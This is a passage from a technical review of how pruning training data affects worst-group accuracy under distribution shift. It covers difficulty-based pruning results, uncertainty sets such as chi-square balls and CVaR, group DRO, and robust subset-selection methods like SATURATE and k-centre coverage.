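A subset's bias level depends only on how many examples it has from each group, where a group is a combination of class and feature. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested whether the choice of examples also matters by fixing the number from each group and varying only their difficulty. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, taking the hardest examples in each group gave worst-group accuracy comparable to or worse than taking random ones.

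A simpler model from Vysogorets and colleagues shows one way this can happen. A classifier separates two equally common classes with a threshold on a single number. Values in the easy class average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those in the hard class average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold with the lowest average error is −0.17, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

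A method that discards typical examples might delete every example within 0.4 of its class average. This would remove 58% of the easy class and 31% of the hard class, raising the hard class from half the data to 62%. The best threshold would still be −0.17, and accuracy on the hard class would not improve. Every threshold between −0.6 and 0.6 already classified all the deleted examples correctly, so each makes exactly as many errors as before.

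Random deletion to the same class sizes has a different effect, because it also removes easy-class examples near the boundary. The best threshold moves to about −0.28, and the error rates become 7.6% and 10.0%. These numbers don't apply directly to a neural network, which also has to learn its features from the remaining examples. But the example helps explain why existing methods in the benchmark rarely improve the worst class, even though they often delete more from easy classes than from hard ones.

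CelebA shows a related problem in real data. Dharmasiri and colleagues don't explain why subsets of the hardest faces did so badly, but their class balancing suggests a reason. Half of a 40% subset is 20% of the dataset, and only about 15% of the faces are blond, so every 40% subset in the table contains all the blond faces, including all 1,387 blond men, the smallest group. The selection rule only determines which non-blond faces to keep.

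If pruning keeps the hardest non-blond faces, the model trains on many that look nearly blond, and it probably becomes less likely to label any face blond. Accuracy would fall most for blond men, because the correlation already makes the model less likely to label them blond. If pruning keeps the easiest, the model trains mostly on clear cases of dark hair and would label doubtful faces blond. That would raise accuracy for blond men and lower it for non-blond people, which fits the drop in average accuracy from 94.9% to 88.0%. Pruning can therefore help or hurt blond men without adding or removing any of them from the training set.

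### Very small subsets of hard examples

Keeping the hardest examples by EL2N fails much more often when the subset is small. With 5% of the data, it did worse than random selection on the worst group in seven of the ten datasets, better in two and equally well in one. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 31.9% with 5% of the data and 68.5% with 10%.

Some of these models did worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time on both of the following tasks. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs, training on the hardest 5% of the data gave an average accuracy of 33.0%. On CivilComments, training on the hardest 10% gave 10.0%. Lack of data can't be the whole reason, because 10% of CivilComments is nearly 27,000 comments. The models seem instead to have learnt something close to the opposite of the right rule.

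Wrong or doubtful labels could produce this result, since EL2N is highest when the preliminary model confidently disagrees with the label. Suppose 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong and those examples all rank hardest. Then every label in the hardest 5% is wrong, as are half of those in the hardest 10% and one in eight of those in the hardest 40%. The same ranking could thus give a useless subset at one size and a workable one at another.

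Coloured MNIST is consistent with this explanation. Its difficulty probably comes mainly from unusual colours, and training on the hardest 5% gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%, compared with zero for a random 5%. But wrong labels may not be the only cause. Dharmasiri and colleagues also cite earlier work that points to poor coverage of ordinary examples, or overfitting to a few peculiar ones. They trained every model for the same total number of updates, which meant up to 5,000 passes over a 2% subset and could have made overfitting worse. The number of passes can't be the whole explanation, though, because models trained on easy subsets made just as many and mostly kept much higher average accuracy.

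Earlier work recommended keeping easy examples when the subset is small, but this mainly improves average accuracy. On Waterbirds, training on the easiest 5% of examples instead of the hardest 5% raised average accuracy from 85.2% to 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 24.8%, well below the 44.7% of a random subset. Such a subset is riskier in practice because its high average hides the failure.

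A smaller correction is to leave out the hardest 3% and keep the next hardest examples. This raised worst-group accuracy where hard subsets had collapsed: at 2% and 5% on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, and at 2%, 5% and 10% on MetaShift. The corrected subsets were often slightly more biased, because the discarded examples included some from the rare groups. The benefit of removing examples the model couldn't learn from apparently outweighed this loss.

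Removing too many of the hardest examples can lower worst-group accuracy. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the 10% of Waterbirds closest to the median score, worst-group accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 68.5% for the hardest 10%. When they kept only 5%, the examples closest to the median did better, at 42.7% compared with 31.9% for the hardest. How many of the hardest examples to remove therefore depends on the size of the subset as well as the dataset.

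For people without group labels, Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest keeping difficult examples in a subset large enough to match the average accuracy of a random one. This is a useful minimum requirement that would catch several of the failures, but meeting it doesn't show that a subset is safe for a shifted deployment. The hardest 5% of Waterbirds fails, with average accuracy ten points below random, while the hardest 10% passes and has higher worst-group accuracy than random. But the hardest 40% of CelebA also passes, with average accuracy of 94.9% compared with 93.4% for random, and its worst-group accuracy is 20 points lower. The hardest 60% of CivilComments averages 92.1%, compared with 90.1% for random, and its worst-group accuracy is 17 points lower.

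### When mild pruning helps

Pruning doesn't always harm the weakest classes. Vysogorets and colleagues report that in *Classification Bias on a Data Diet* (Pote, Adnan and colleagues, 2023), pruning with EL2N gave higher accuracy on these classes than training on the full dataset, when 80% to 90% of the data was kept.

In the newer benchmark, mild pruning also improves worst-class accuracy on some datasets but not all. In the CIFAR-100 table above, keeping 80% of the data with GraNd raises worst-class accuracy from 35.8% with the full data to 39.0%, and lowers average accuracy by less than a point. On CIFAR-10 the worst class gains only 0.3 points, and on TinyImageNet it loses two.

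The order in which pruning removes examples could explain both these findings and the failures. Pruning removes the easiest examples first, many of them from classes that the model already handles well. The harder classes then make up a larger share of the training set, while every class keeps plenty of ordinary examples. Deeper pruning runs out of redundant examples and starts to remove the ones that teach the model what a typical member of a class looks like. Examples with doubtful labels also make up a growing share of what remains. If this explanation is right, an improvement when 80% of the data is kept gives no reason to expect one at 30%, and GraNd's worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 did fall from 39.0% to 12.3% between those sizes.

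Pruning can also improve fairness when examples are chosen for that purpose. *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (Zayed et al., 2023) enlarged three text classification datasets with counterfactual examples, such as a copy of each sentence with the gender changed, then selected originals and copies by their effect on standard fairness measures. Models trained on at most half of each enlarged dataset were fairer than models trained on all of it. But this method required knowing which attribute to protect and having matching examples for both sides of it, so the result doesn't show that selecting for average accuracy would also improve fairness.

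### New sources of data

Most of the evidence on pruned data and shift covers cases where the proportions of groups change but the classes and groups stay the same as in training. A new hospital or camera can also change what the inputs look like. A model might do well on every known group and still fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner, so group results don't replace tests on data from new sources.

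The few tests covered here had mixed results, but most of the effects were small. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning caused little average loss on the 17 collections of distorted or restyled images mentioned in the previous section. This suggests that pruning with their distance-based score does little harm on average when image style changes, but the average could hide a large loss on one collection, or on some classes within each.

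For text, *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* tests pruning on data from the training source and on data from elsewhere. When EL2N pruning removed 5% to 25% of the texts, hardest first, results stayed close to those of random pruning on both kinds of data. In another comparison, removing difficult texts beat random pruning on an outside dataset, EXIST, but not on data from the original source. If that result holds more widely, someone testing on data from the training source could reject a subset that would have worked better elsewhere.

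He and colleagues tested dynamic uncertainty pruning on ImageNet-O, a collection of images from classes that are absent from the training data. The model has to recognise that these images are unfamiliar. Guessing scores about 16.7%, and perfect detection scores 100%. Pruning 30% of ImageNet changed the score from 21.98% to 22.61%, which is a tiny difference, and both scores are close to guessing. The test doesn't measure how accurate the model is on known classes photographed under new conditions.

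A difficulty score may need changing even before deployment shift is considered. *Data-Centric Diet* (2023) studies pruning for models that outline an organ in medical scans, trained on combined datasets from different hospitals. In CT images, the pancreas fills only a small part of the picture, so an EL2N score computed over the whole image mostly reflects errors in the background. Restricting the score to the target organ worked better, and training on the pruned data gave better results than training on the full combined dataset. This suggests that pooled hospital data can contain scans that are better left out. Those scans might still be useful for a hospital outside the pool, because a scan that looks like noise among the original hospitals may resemble the new hospital's routine scans.

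## Describing a deployment that is not yet known

How wide an uncertainty set needs to be depends on what is known about the deployment. A sample of deployment data can replace the set. If there is no sample but there is a list of groups whose shares might change, the set consists of mixtures of those groups. Without either, the set has to allow a range of weights on individual examples.

### Selecting for a known target

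Hulkund and colleagues call their small deployment sample a query set, which may or may not have labels. They tested using it to select training data for four deployments in each of five datasets. In the dataset of street photographs of trees, training on a hand-made subset with 9% of the images raised accuracy for the city of Surrey from 35% to 86%.

Automatic methods did best when given the frequency of each class in the deployment. One simple method samples the training data to match those frequencies. Its best subset beat the full data in nine of the twelve classification deployments, tied in two and lost in one. Unlabelled query images were much less useful. Keeping the training images most similar to them beat the full data in only six of twenty deployments and lost in thirteen. These figures use each method's best result over several settings, so someone who had to guess the settings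 could do worse.

*Exploration into gradient-based coreset methods for targeted subset selection* (Zhu, Hulkund and Beery) presents Grad-Match-ACF, a gradient-matching method that also aligns the number of examples kept per class with the deployment's class frequencies. It did best in most deployments on the same benchmark and ran up to 18 times faster than leading gradient-matching methods, although Zhu and colleagues think its scaling could still be improved. Its predecessor, *GRAD-MATCH*, can match the gradient of a validation set instead of the training set, so a labelled deployment sample could also serve directly as the target.

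A labelled sample is sometimes more useful for training than for selection. In one of Hulkund and colleagues' wildlife deployments, training on the 302 labelled query images gave 78% accuracy, compared with 34% for all 130,000 training images and 49% for the best subset. But training on the query set alone did worse than training on the full data in 16 of the 20 deployments.

### Mixtures of named groups

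Suppose there is no sample, but people know which groups might become more common. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, guard against every mixture of the group distributions $P_g$:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{mix}}=\Big\{\sum_g b_gP_g:\ b_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g b_g=1\Big\}.$$

Each group is a combination of a label and a spurious feature, as in the hospital example. The worst mixture is again a single group, by the earlier linearity argument.

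*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes that this argument doesn't apply to measures that are ratios of expectations. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, combines two such ratios. Suppose one group has 90 positives and 10 negatives, and a model gets half the positives and all the negatives right. Its balanced accuracy is 75%. In a second group, it gets all 10 positives and half of the 90 negatives right, which also gives 75%. Together the groups contain 100 positives and 100 negatives, with 55 of each right, so balanced accuracy on the mixture is 55%, a drop that checking each group separately would not reveal.

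Guarding against every mixture can also be too pessimistic. If one of ten wildlife cameras is broken and nobody can identify the animals in its pictures, the worst-camera error will be high for every training subset and will barely help choose between them. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) suggests limiting the weight on any one group. If no camera may have more than a third of the weight, the worst case is the average error on the three worst cameras, so two working cameras still affect the choice.

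The losses also have to come from data on which the model still makes errors. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA until they classified almost every training image correctly. Worst-group test accuracy was then 41.1% whether training minimised the average loss or the worst group's loss. With much stronger regularisation, which prevented a perfect fit, it was 37.8% when minimising the average loss and 86.7% when minimising the worst group's loss. The training losses of a perfectly fitted model would likewise give a selector very little information about which group is weakest.

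### A ball of reweightings

Someone who can't name the groups can still limit how far the weights on individual examples may move. Tanaka and colleagues start with a weight of 1 on each of $n$ examples and allow every weight vector within a Euclidean distance $S$ of that point:

$$\mathcal{W}=\{w\in\mathbb{R}^n:\ \|w-\mathbf{1}\|_2\le S\}.$$

The possible deployments are represented by vectors of example weights in an L2 ball around uniform weights. The ball's radius is the distance the weight vector moves when the weight of each of the $n^+$ positive examples changes from 1 to $a$, which is $\sqrt{n^+}\,|a-1|$. With 50 positives among 100 examples and $a=1.5$, the radius is 3.54.

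Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 validation examples wrong, and the total weight must stay at 100. The worst weighting raises all the errors by the same amount $u$ and lowers each of the 90 correct examples by $u/9$. The radius limits $u$:

$$10u^2+90\left(\frac{u}{9}\right)^2=3.54^2,\qquad\text{so } u\approx1.06.$$

Each error now weighs about 2.06, and the worst weighted error is $10\times2.06/100$, or 20.6%.

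The class change behind this radius could not raise the error as much as the worst weighting in the ball. Even if all ten errors were positives, raising the weight of every positive to 1.5 would give an error of $15/125$, or 12%. The ball's worst-case error is higher because the ball also includes weightings that raise the weight of the errors but not of the correctly classified positives.

A more general way to limit the weights is an $f$-divergence ball. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and the importance weight $w=q/p$ defined earlier, the ball is

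$$\mathcal{U}_f=\big\{Q:\ \mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]\le\delta\big\}.$$

The distribution $Q$ may put weight only where $P$ does. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence in the form used in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020). If the weights are nonnegative and sum to $n$, an L2 ball of radius $S$ is a chi-square ball with $\delta=S^2/(2n)$, so the radius of 3.54 in the example corresponds to $\delta=0.0625$.

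The general formula in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) implies that the worst-case weight always rises with the loss, and that $f$ determines how steeply. With chi-square, the weight rises linearly as long as no weight reaches zero. With KL, it rises exponentially, so a few very large losses can receive much of the weight.

### Tail loss as a worst case

Tail loss puts a cap on each weight separately. For $N$ equally weighted examples with losses $\ell_i$, Levy and colleagues define it as

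$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{q}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^N q_i\ell_i:\ 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha N},\ \sum_i q_i=1\Big\}.$$

No example may count for more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight. If the original weights $p_i$ are unequal, example $i$ can therefore have a weight of at most $p_i/\alpha$, as in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010).

Take ten examples, eight with a loss of 0.1, one with 1.0 and one with 3.0. The mean loss is 0.48. For the worst 20%, each weight can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5, so the maximum puts half the weight on each of the two largest losses:

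$$0.5\times3.0+0.5\times1.0=2.0.$$

This is the mean of the worst two examples. If the chosen fraction isn't a whole number of examples, the remaining weight goes to the next largest loss. For the worst 25%, each example's weight is capped at 0.4, and the tail loss is $0.4\times3.0+0.4\times1.0+0.2\times0.1=1.62$.

There is an equivalent formula that replaces the search over $N$ weights with a search for one threshold $\eta$:

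$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)\Big\}.$$

In the example, $\eta=1$ gives $1+\tfrac12\times2=2.0$.

Limiting tail loss can protect groups that nobody has identified. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that if $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group, no group's average loss can exceed $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$. A deployment consisting only of a group with share $\alpha$ gives its members $1/\alpha$ times their original weight and everyone else zero, which the cap allows. Larger groups need smaller increases in weight. One only needs to know a lower limit on group size. But the bound can be very loose, because the worst 5% of examples may come from many groups and have much higher losses than any group's average.

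### Choosing the radius

If someone has a deployment sample but worries that it is small, the set only has to cover sampling error. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives a radius for this purpose. With $n$ sampled examples and $m$ categories, it is

$$\delta=\frac{f''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95},$$

where the last factor is the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. For 500 examples in two groups, this gives $\delta=3.84/1000\approx0.0038$. If 5% of the sample belongs to the minority, the ball allows a true share from about 3.1% to 6.9%.

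This radius shrinks as the sample grows, but more training data would not reduce uncertainty about a future shift. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) therefore keeps the radius fixed for any training set size, and uses $\delta=0.5$ in its experiments. The table gives the largest share that a group with 5% of the data could reach at several radii.

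| What the radius covers | Divergence | $\delta$ | Largest share of the 5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error with 500 deployment examples | chi-square | 0.0038 | 6.9% |
| The L2 ball of radius 3.54 | chi-square | 0.0625 | 12.7% |
| The shift in Hu and colleagues' experiments | KL | 0.5 | 38% |
| A deployment containing only this group | chi-square | 9.5 | 100% |

Hu and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to balance ordinary error against sensitivity to shift. Cross-validation can show how much a larger radius would increase error on data like the training data. Someone still has to judge which shares are plausible, because cross-validation can't show how far the deployment data will shift.

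### What no reweighting can express

Every set described so far only reweights the training data, so none can include inputs that are absent from it. The pool of tree photographs had no images from Los Angeles or Washington. Hand-made subsets from other cities raised accuracy from 16% to 38% for Los Angeles and from 14% to 39% for Washington, still far below the 86% for Surrey and Calgary, whose images were in the pool.

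It also matters whether the set is built around the full data or the subset. If selection has removed a whole group, someone who measures worst-case loss only on the subset will not see the loss on that group.

A Wasserstein ball can include inputs absent from the training data. Wasserstein distance measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. If the hottest training day was 35 degrees, a deployment at 36 degrees lies outside every KL ball but only one degree from the hottest training examples. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises divergence balls such as KL for leaving out relevant distributions. But a Wasserstein ball requires a meaningful distance between inputs, which is harder to define for photographs than for temperatures. It also requires an assumption about the labels of inputs that nobody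 has observed.

Reweighting can fail when the relation between input and label changes, even if similar inputs appear in the training data. Suppose a clinic lowers the blood-sugar level at which it diagnoses diabetes. Patients between the new and old thresholds were all labeled "healthy" in training but are now labeled "diabetic". The old records contain no such patient with the new label, so no reweighting of them can represent the change.

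When similar inputs in the training data have different labels, weighting individual examples can change the proportion of each label among those inputs. Tanaka and colleagues assume covariate shift, but their L2 ball also allows this. For example, it includes weightings that raise the weight of a sick patient and lower that of a healthy patient with nearly identical measurements, whereas a pure covariate shift would change both weights by about the same factor.

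### When only outliers matter

A set that allows large weights on a few examples can make the result depend mostly on bad data. In the earlier example with ten losses, the worst-10% tail loss is 3.0 and comes entirely from one example. If that example is mislabeled, the worst-case loss measures how badly the model fits an incorrect label.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, minimising tail loss or the worst loss in a chi-square ball gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and in the worst of four overlapping demographic groups. They then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. Both worst-case methods became stable and performed well. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both methods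 perform much worse again but barely affected ordinary training.

Their remedy is to ignore a small fraction of the highest losses before computing the worst case. Ignoring the largest of the ten losses cuts the worst-20% tail loss from 2.0 to 0.6. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also adds safeguards against noise to a worst-case method. Like pruning the hardest examples, ignoring the highest losses can discard rare groups along with wrong labels.

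### The objection to unstructured balls

Hu and colleagues found a problem that exists even with perfectly clean data. With 0–1 loss, which counts each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, an $f$-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. The worst case can only move weight from correct examples to errors, so the result depends on how many errors there are and not on where they occur. For a chi-square ball and an ordinary error rate $e$, the worst-case error is

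$$e+\sqrt{2\delta\,e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 100%, and it rises whenever $e$ rises.

In the earlier comparison, subset A has 5.9% error on the training distribution and subset B has 10.5%, but A fails on 80% of the minority and B on 20%. With $\delta=0.0625$, the worst-case errors are 14.2% for A and 21.3% for B. Making the ball larger never brings B's worst-case error below A's, and eventually both reach 100% and the criterion can't separate them. A selector that uses this criterion would choose A, as average-case selection would.

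The same objection applies to scoring fixed models with Tanaka and colleagues' L2 ball over validation weights. Any two models with ten errors in 100 examples get the same score of 20.6%, even if one model's errors all fall in a single group. The objection doesn't refute their whole method, which also considers changes in the training weights.

Classifiers are usually trained on smoother losses that also depend on how confident a wrong answer is. Hu and colleagues show that, for a broad class of these losses, training against the ball still produces the best classifier for the training distribution, given unlimited data and a completely flexible model. For practical binary classifiers, they show that it corresponds to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which can change the model but also makes it more sensitive to outliers. In regression, however, people often train and test with the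 same loss, so training against a ball can make predictions more robust as measured by the test loss.

Their remedy is to give all examples in a group the same weight. If group $g$ has training share $a_g$ and weight $w_g$, the structured set is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{group}}=\Big\{\sum_g a_gw_gP_g:\ w_g\ge0,\ \sum_g a_gw_g=1,\ \sum_g a_gf(w_g)\le\delta\Big\}.$$

The worst case can now put more weight on a weak group, but not on the errors within that group in particular. With a KL divergence, worst-case selection picks A when $\delta$ is below about 0.035 and B when it is above. At that radius, the minority's share can reach 11.8%, where the two subsets tie. If $\delta$ is large enough, the set includes every mixture of the groups.

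Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training, an unstructured KL ball and a structured one in 12 tests with linear classifiers. They grouped examples by class or subcategory and measured the worst error when group shares changed. The structured method beat ordinary training in 11 tests and roughly matched it in the other. The unstructured ball beat ordinary training in only two tests and did worse in nine. On the Adult dataset, the worst-case error was 19.1% for the structured method and 30.4% for the other two.

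These tests favour the structured method because they use the same groups and radius for training and evaluation. They don't show how it would perform if the deployment changed in some other way. Hu and colleagues suggest forming groups from classes, subcategories, or the time and place of collection, because they expect that examples collected together are likely to become more or less common together. But if each group mixes easy and difficult cases, a deployment could contain many more difficult ones without any change in the group shares, and the structured set would not include that shift.

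## The worst-case subset problem and why it is hard

In worst-case selection, the training subset is chosen first and the deployment distribution second. The model can be trained before or after the distribution is known. A model trained afterwards can adapt to the shift, but one trained beforehand has to work for every distribution in the uncertainty set.

### Two orders of decision

Suppose a company keeps a small archive of examples and retrains its model once it knows how the deployment differs. Let $v_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is kept and 0 if it is deleted, and let $w_i$ be its importance weight. Training on the archive then gives the model

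$$\theta(v,w)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{\sum_i v_iw_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i v_iw_i}+\rho(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\rho$ is a penalty that discourages extreme parameters. The selection problem is

$$\min_{v}\ \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\ L_w\big(\theta(v,w)\big),$$

where $L_w$ is the loss in a deployment with weights $w$. Tanaka and colleagues use this order, with the error on weighted validation data as $L_w$. The model minimises the loss on the kept examples and not $L_w$ itself, so retraining helps only as far as those examples represent the deployment.

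If the model instead ships inside a device that nobody will update, it has to be trained before the shift. The problem is then

$$\min_{v}\ \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\ L_w\big(\theta(v)\big),$$

where $\theta(v)$ does not depend on $w$. This is the worst-case criterion from the first section.

The two orders can favour different subsets. For example, suppose a courier company's model again predicts one delivery time for every parcel. Mainland deliveries take 2 days. Of the island deliveries, 55% take 8 days and 45% take 12. Next year the company will serve either only the mainland or only the islands, and it can keep only two past deliveries for training. The loss is the squared error in days.

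| Deliveries kept | Prediction fixed in advance | Worst loss if fixed | Worst loss if refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days and 8 days | 5 days | 27.0 | 7.2 |
| 2 days and 12 days | 7 days | 25.0 | 8.8 |

A fixed model has to compromise between the mainland and the islands, and the 12-day delivery gives the better compromise. If the company moves to the islands, a refitted model uses only the island delivery, and the 8-day delivery is closer than the 12-day one to the island average of 9.8 days. Every other pair does worse under both orders.

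Robust training on a subset chosen for average accuracy is something else again. It minimises the worst weighted loss over the examples that are left:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\ \frac{\sum_i v_iw_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i v_iw_i}.$$

A deleted example has $v_i=0$, so its term is zero however large $w_i$ is. If islands make up 5% of past deliveries, average-case selection keeps two mainland deliveries. Robust training on that pair still predicts 2 days, and the loss on the islands is 64.8. If selection keeps a few rare examples, robust training can give them more weight, but the model then depends heavily on them.

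### Why exact solution is out of reach

There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 examples out of 100, and an exhaustive search would have to find the worst weights in the uncertainty set for each one. That is fairly easy for a fixed model, because the worst weights emphasise the examples with the highest losses. If the model is refitted for each candidate set of weights, testing each set requires training a new model.

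The worst distribution also changes with the subset. Adding island deliveries may improve the model on the islands until the mainland becomes the worst case, after which more island deliveries won't reduce the worst-case error. A single ranking of examples, computed in advance, can't account for this. Tanaka and colleagues therefore replace the exact problem with an upper bound on the worst-case error and reduce that bound greedily.

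### How greedy selection fails

Greedy selection adds whichever example helps most at each step. Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, study problems such as where to place environmental sensors when the measurements have to serve several possible objectives. An earlier conference version, *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, describes the problem as a game. One player chooses a set $A$ of at most $k$ items, and an opponent who has seen $A$ picks the scenario in which it is least useful:

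$$\max_{|A|\le k}\ \min_i\ F_i(A).$$

Here $F_i(A)$ is the usefulness of $A$ in scenario $i$. Krause and colleagues assume that adding an item never reduces usefulness and that returns diminish, a property known as submodularity. For any sets $A\subseteq B$ and any item $s$ outside $B$,

$$F(A\cup\{s\})-F(A)\ \ge\ F(B\cup\{s\})-F(B).$$

With only one scenario, greedy selection reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. But the minimum of several submodular functions need not be submodular, so the guarantee no longer holds. In a simplified version of their example, two of three items can be kept, and the item values add up.

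| Item | Value in scenario 1 | Value in scenario 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialist for scenario 1 | $n$ | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist for scenario 2 | 0 | $n$ | 0 |

Greedy selection takes the generalist first, because either specialist alone has a minimum of zero. Adding one specialist then leaves the other scenario at 1, so the final minimum is 1. Choosing the two specialists would have given a minimum of $n$, which can be arbitrarily large. An example from a rare group is often a specialist in this sense, since it may be useful only alongside examples from other groups.

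Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best minimum achievable with the same number of items, even if the fraction may shrink exponentially with the size of the problem. (Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.) Suppose every item is either useful or useless in each scenario. The best minimum is then positive only if some $k$ items cover all the scenarios, meaning that each scenario has at least one useful item among them. An algorithm that guaranteed any positive fraction would have to find such a cover whenever one exists, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

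Their algorithm, SATURATE, avoids this barrier by allowing a larger set. It works as follows:

1. Pick a target value $c$ for the worst scenario.
2. Cap each scenario's usefulness at $c$ and average the capped values.
3. Add items greedily until the average reaches $c$, which happens only when every scenario has reached it.
4. Raise $c$ if the resulting set is small enough, lower it if not, and repeat.

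In the example with $n=10$ and a target of 10, each specialist adds 5 to the average and the generalist adds 1, so SATURATE picks the two specialists. Progress in a single scenario raises the average, but improving a scenario beyond the target does not, because scores are capped there.

SATURATE's minimum is at least as high as the best that any $k$ items can achieve, provided that it may use up to $\alpha k$ items. For whole-number values,

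$$\alpha=1+\ln\Big(\max_s\sum_iF_i(\{s\})\Big).$$

If the most useful single item has a total value of 100 across the scenarios, $\alpha$ is about 5.6, so matching the best 1,000-item subset could take up to 5,600 items. Krause and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm with a substantially better size guarantee is unlikely to exist.

The extra room may be unnecessary in practice. In a test with $\alpha=1$, SATURATE chose rainfall measurement sites from 167 locations in the Pacific Northwest. The largest remaining uncertainty at any location was far lower than with greedy selection. On the same measure, SATURATE came close to a carefully tuned search method, and beat it when choosing 30 or more sites.

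The guarantee does not carry over directly to a trained model's accuracy. It assumes that adding examples never makes a model worse, but Hulkund and colleagues found subsets that produced better models than the full data did. The guarantee applies more naturally to a proxy for accuracy, such as how closely the kept examples cover each group. SATURATE also needs a finite list of scenarios. For mixtures of named groups, listing the groups is enough because the worst mixture is a single group, but a ball of reweightings contains infinitely many distributions.

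### Protection by coverage

Selecting for coverage doesn't require a list of scenarios. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose the subset $S$ with the smallest covering radius, which is the largest distance from any training input to its nearest kept one:

$$r(S)=\max_i\ \min_{j\in S}\ d(x_i,x_j).$$

This is the k-centre problem. Sener and Savarese used it to choose which images people should label, so the method doesn't require labels for images it hasn't chosen yet. A greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the input farthest from the current subset achieves a radius at most twice the smallest possible. Distances obey the triangle inequality, which prevents the earlier failure of greedy selection.

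Sener and Savarese's bound on the average loss over the full dataset rests on these premises:

- The loss never exceeds $L$ and changes by at most $\lambda^\ell$ per unit of distance.
- The probability of each label changes by at most $\lambda^\eta$ per unit of distance.
- The model has zero loss on every kept example.

With $C$ classes, the average loss is then, with high probability, at most

$$r(S)\,K,\qquad K=\lambda^\ell+\lambda^\eta LC,$$

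plus a term that shrinks as the full dataset grows.

The bound is about the average, but its proof also gives protection against reweighting. As Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, points out, the proof compares each example with its nearest kept one and only then takes an average. If $d_i$ is the distance from example $i$ to its nearest kept one, the expected loss on example $i$ is at most $Kd_i$. For any weights $q_i$ that add up to 1 and don't depend on random variation in the labels, it follows that

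$$\sum_i q_i\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\ \le\ K\sum_i q_id_i\ \le\ K\,r(S).$$

Suppose a crop model's training days range from 0 to 40 degrees, and the kept days are at 5, 15, 25 and 35 degrees. Every training day is within 5 degrees of a kept one. If $K$ is 0.02 per degree, the expected loss is at most 0.1 on every training day, and therefore also in a deployment made up entirely of hot days. If the same smoothness holds slightly beyond the training range, a day at 41 degrees, which is 6 degrees from the nearest kept day, has an expected loss of at most 0.12.

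CRAIG, the gradient-matching method, instead minimises a sum of distances, which can leave a few examples far from every kept one. If the weights are capped, as in tail loss, the relevant quantity is the mean distance of the farthest examples, such as the farthest 5%. Minimising the radius is the extreme case and protects against any weights.

### Where the covering argument breaks down

Keeping the radius small can take far more examples in high dimensions. Suppose the crop model used ten measurements, each ranging from 0 to 40, and the distance between two days were the largest difference in any measurement. If the data filled the whole range, keeping the radius at 5 would take $4^{10}$ examples, or just over a million, instead of the four needed for one measurement. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, which reduces the problem, and measuring distance between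 features from a trained network can reduce it further. But using those features requires showing that the loss and the labels change smoothly with that distance.

The smoothness constant can also be enormous. For a network of $h$ layers, Sener and Savarese prove that the loss changes by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C-1}}{C}\,a^{h}$$

per unit of distance, where $a$ is the largest total of input weights for any neuron. With ten classes, 20 layers and $a=2$, this is about 315,000. They note that shrinking the weights reduces $a$ without changing the predicted labels. However, this also makes the predicted probabilities more equal, so the loss on the kept examples would no longer be zero. Their theory uses the distance between predicted and true probabilities as the loss and doesn't extend to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, although they used cross-entropy in their experiments.

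Sener and Savarese call zero training error "not an entirely realistic assumption". Equilbey shows that the proof needs a stronger assumption, which is zero expected loss over all the labels a kept input could have. With 0–1 loss, this rules out keeping any input whose label is uncertain. For example, a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7 violates this assumption even if the model predicts the recorded label.

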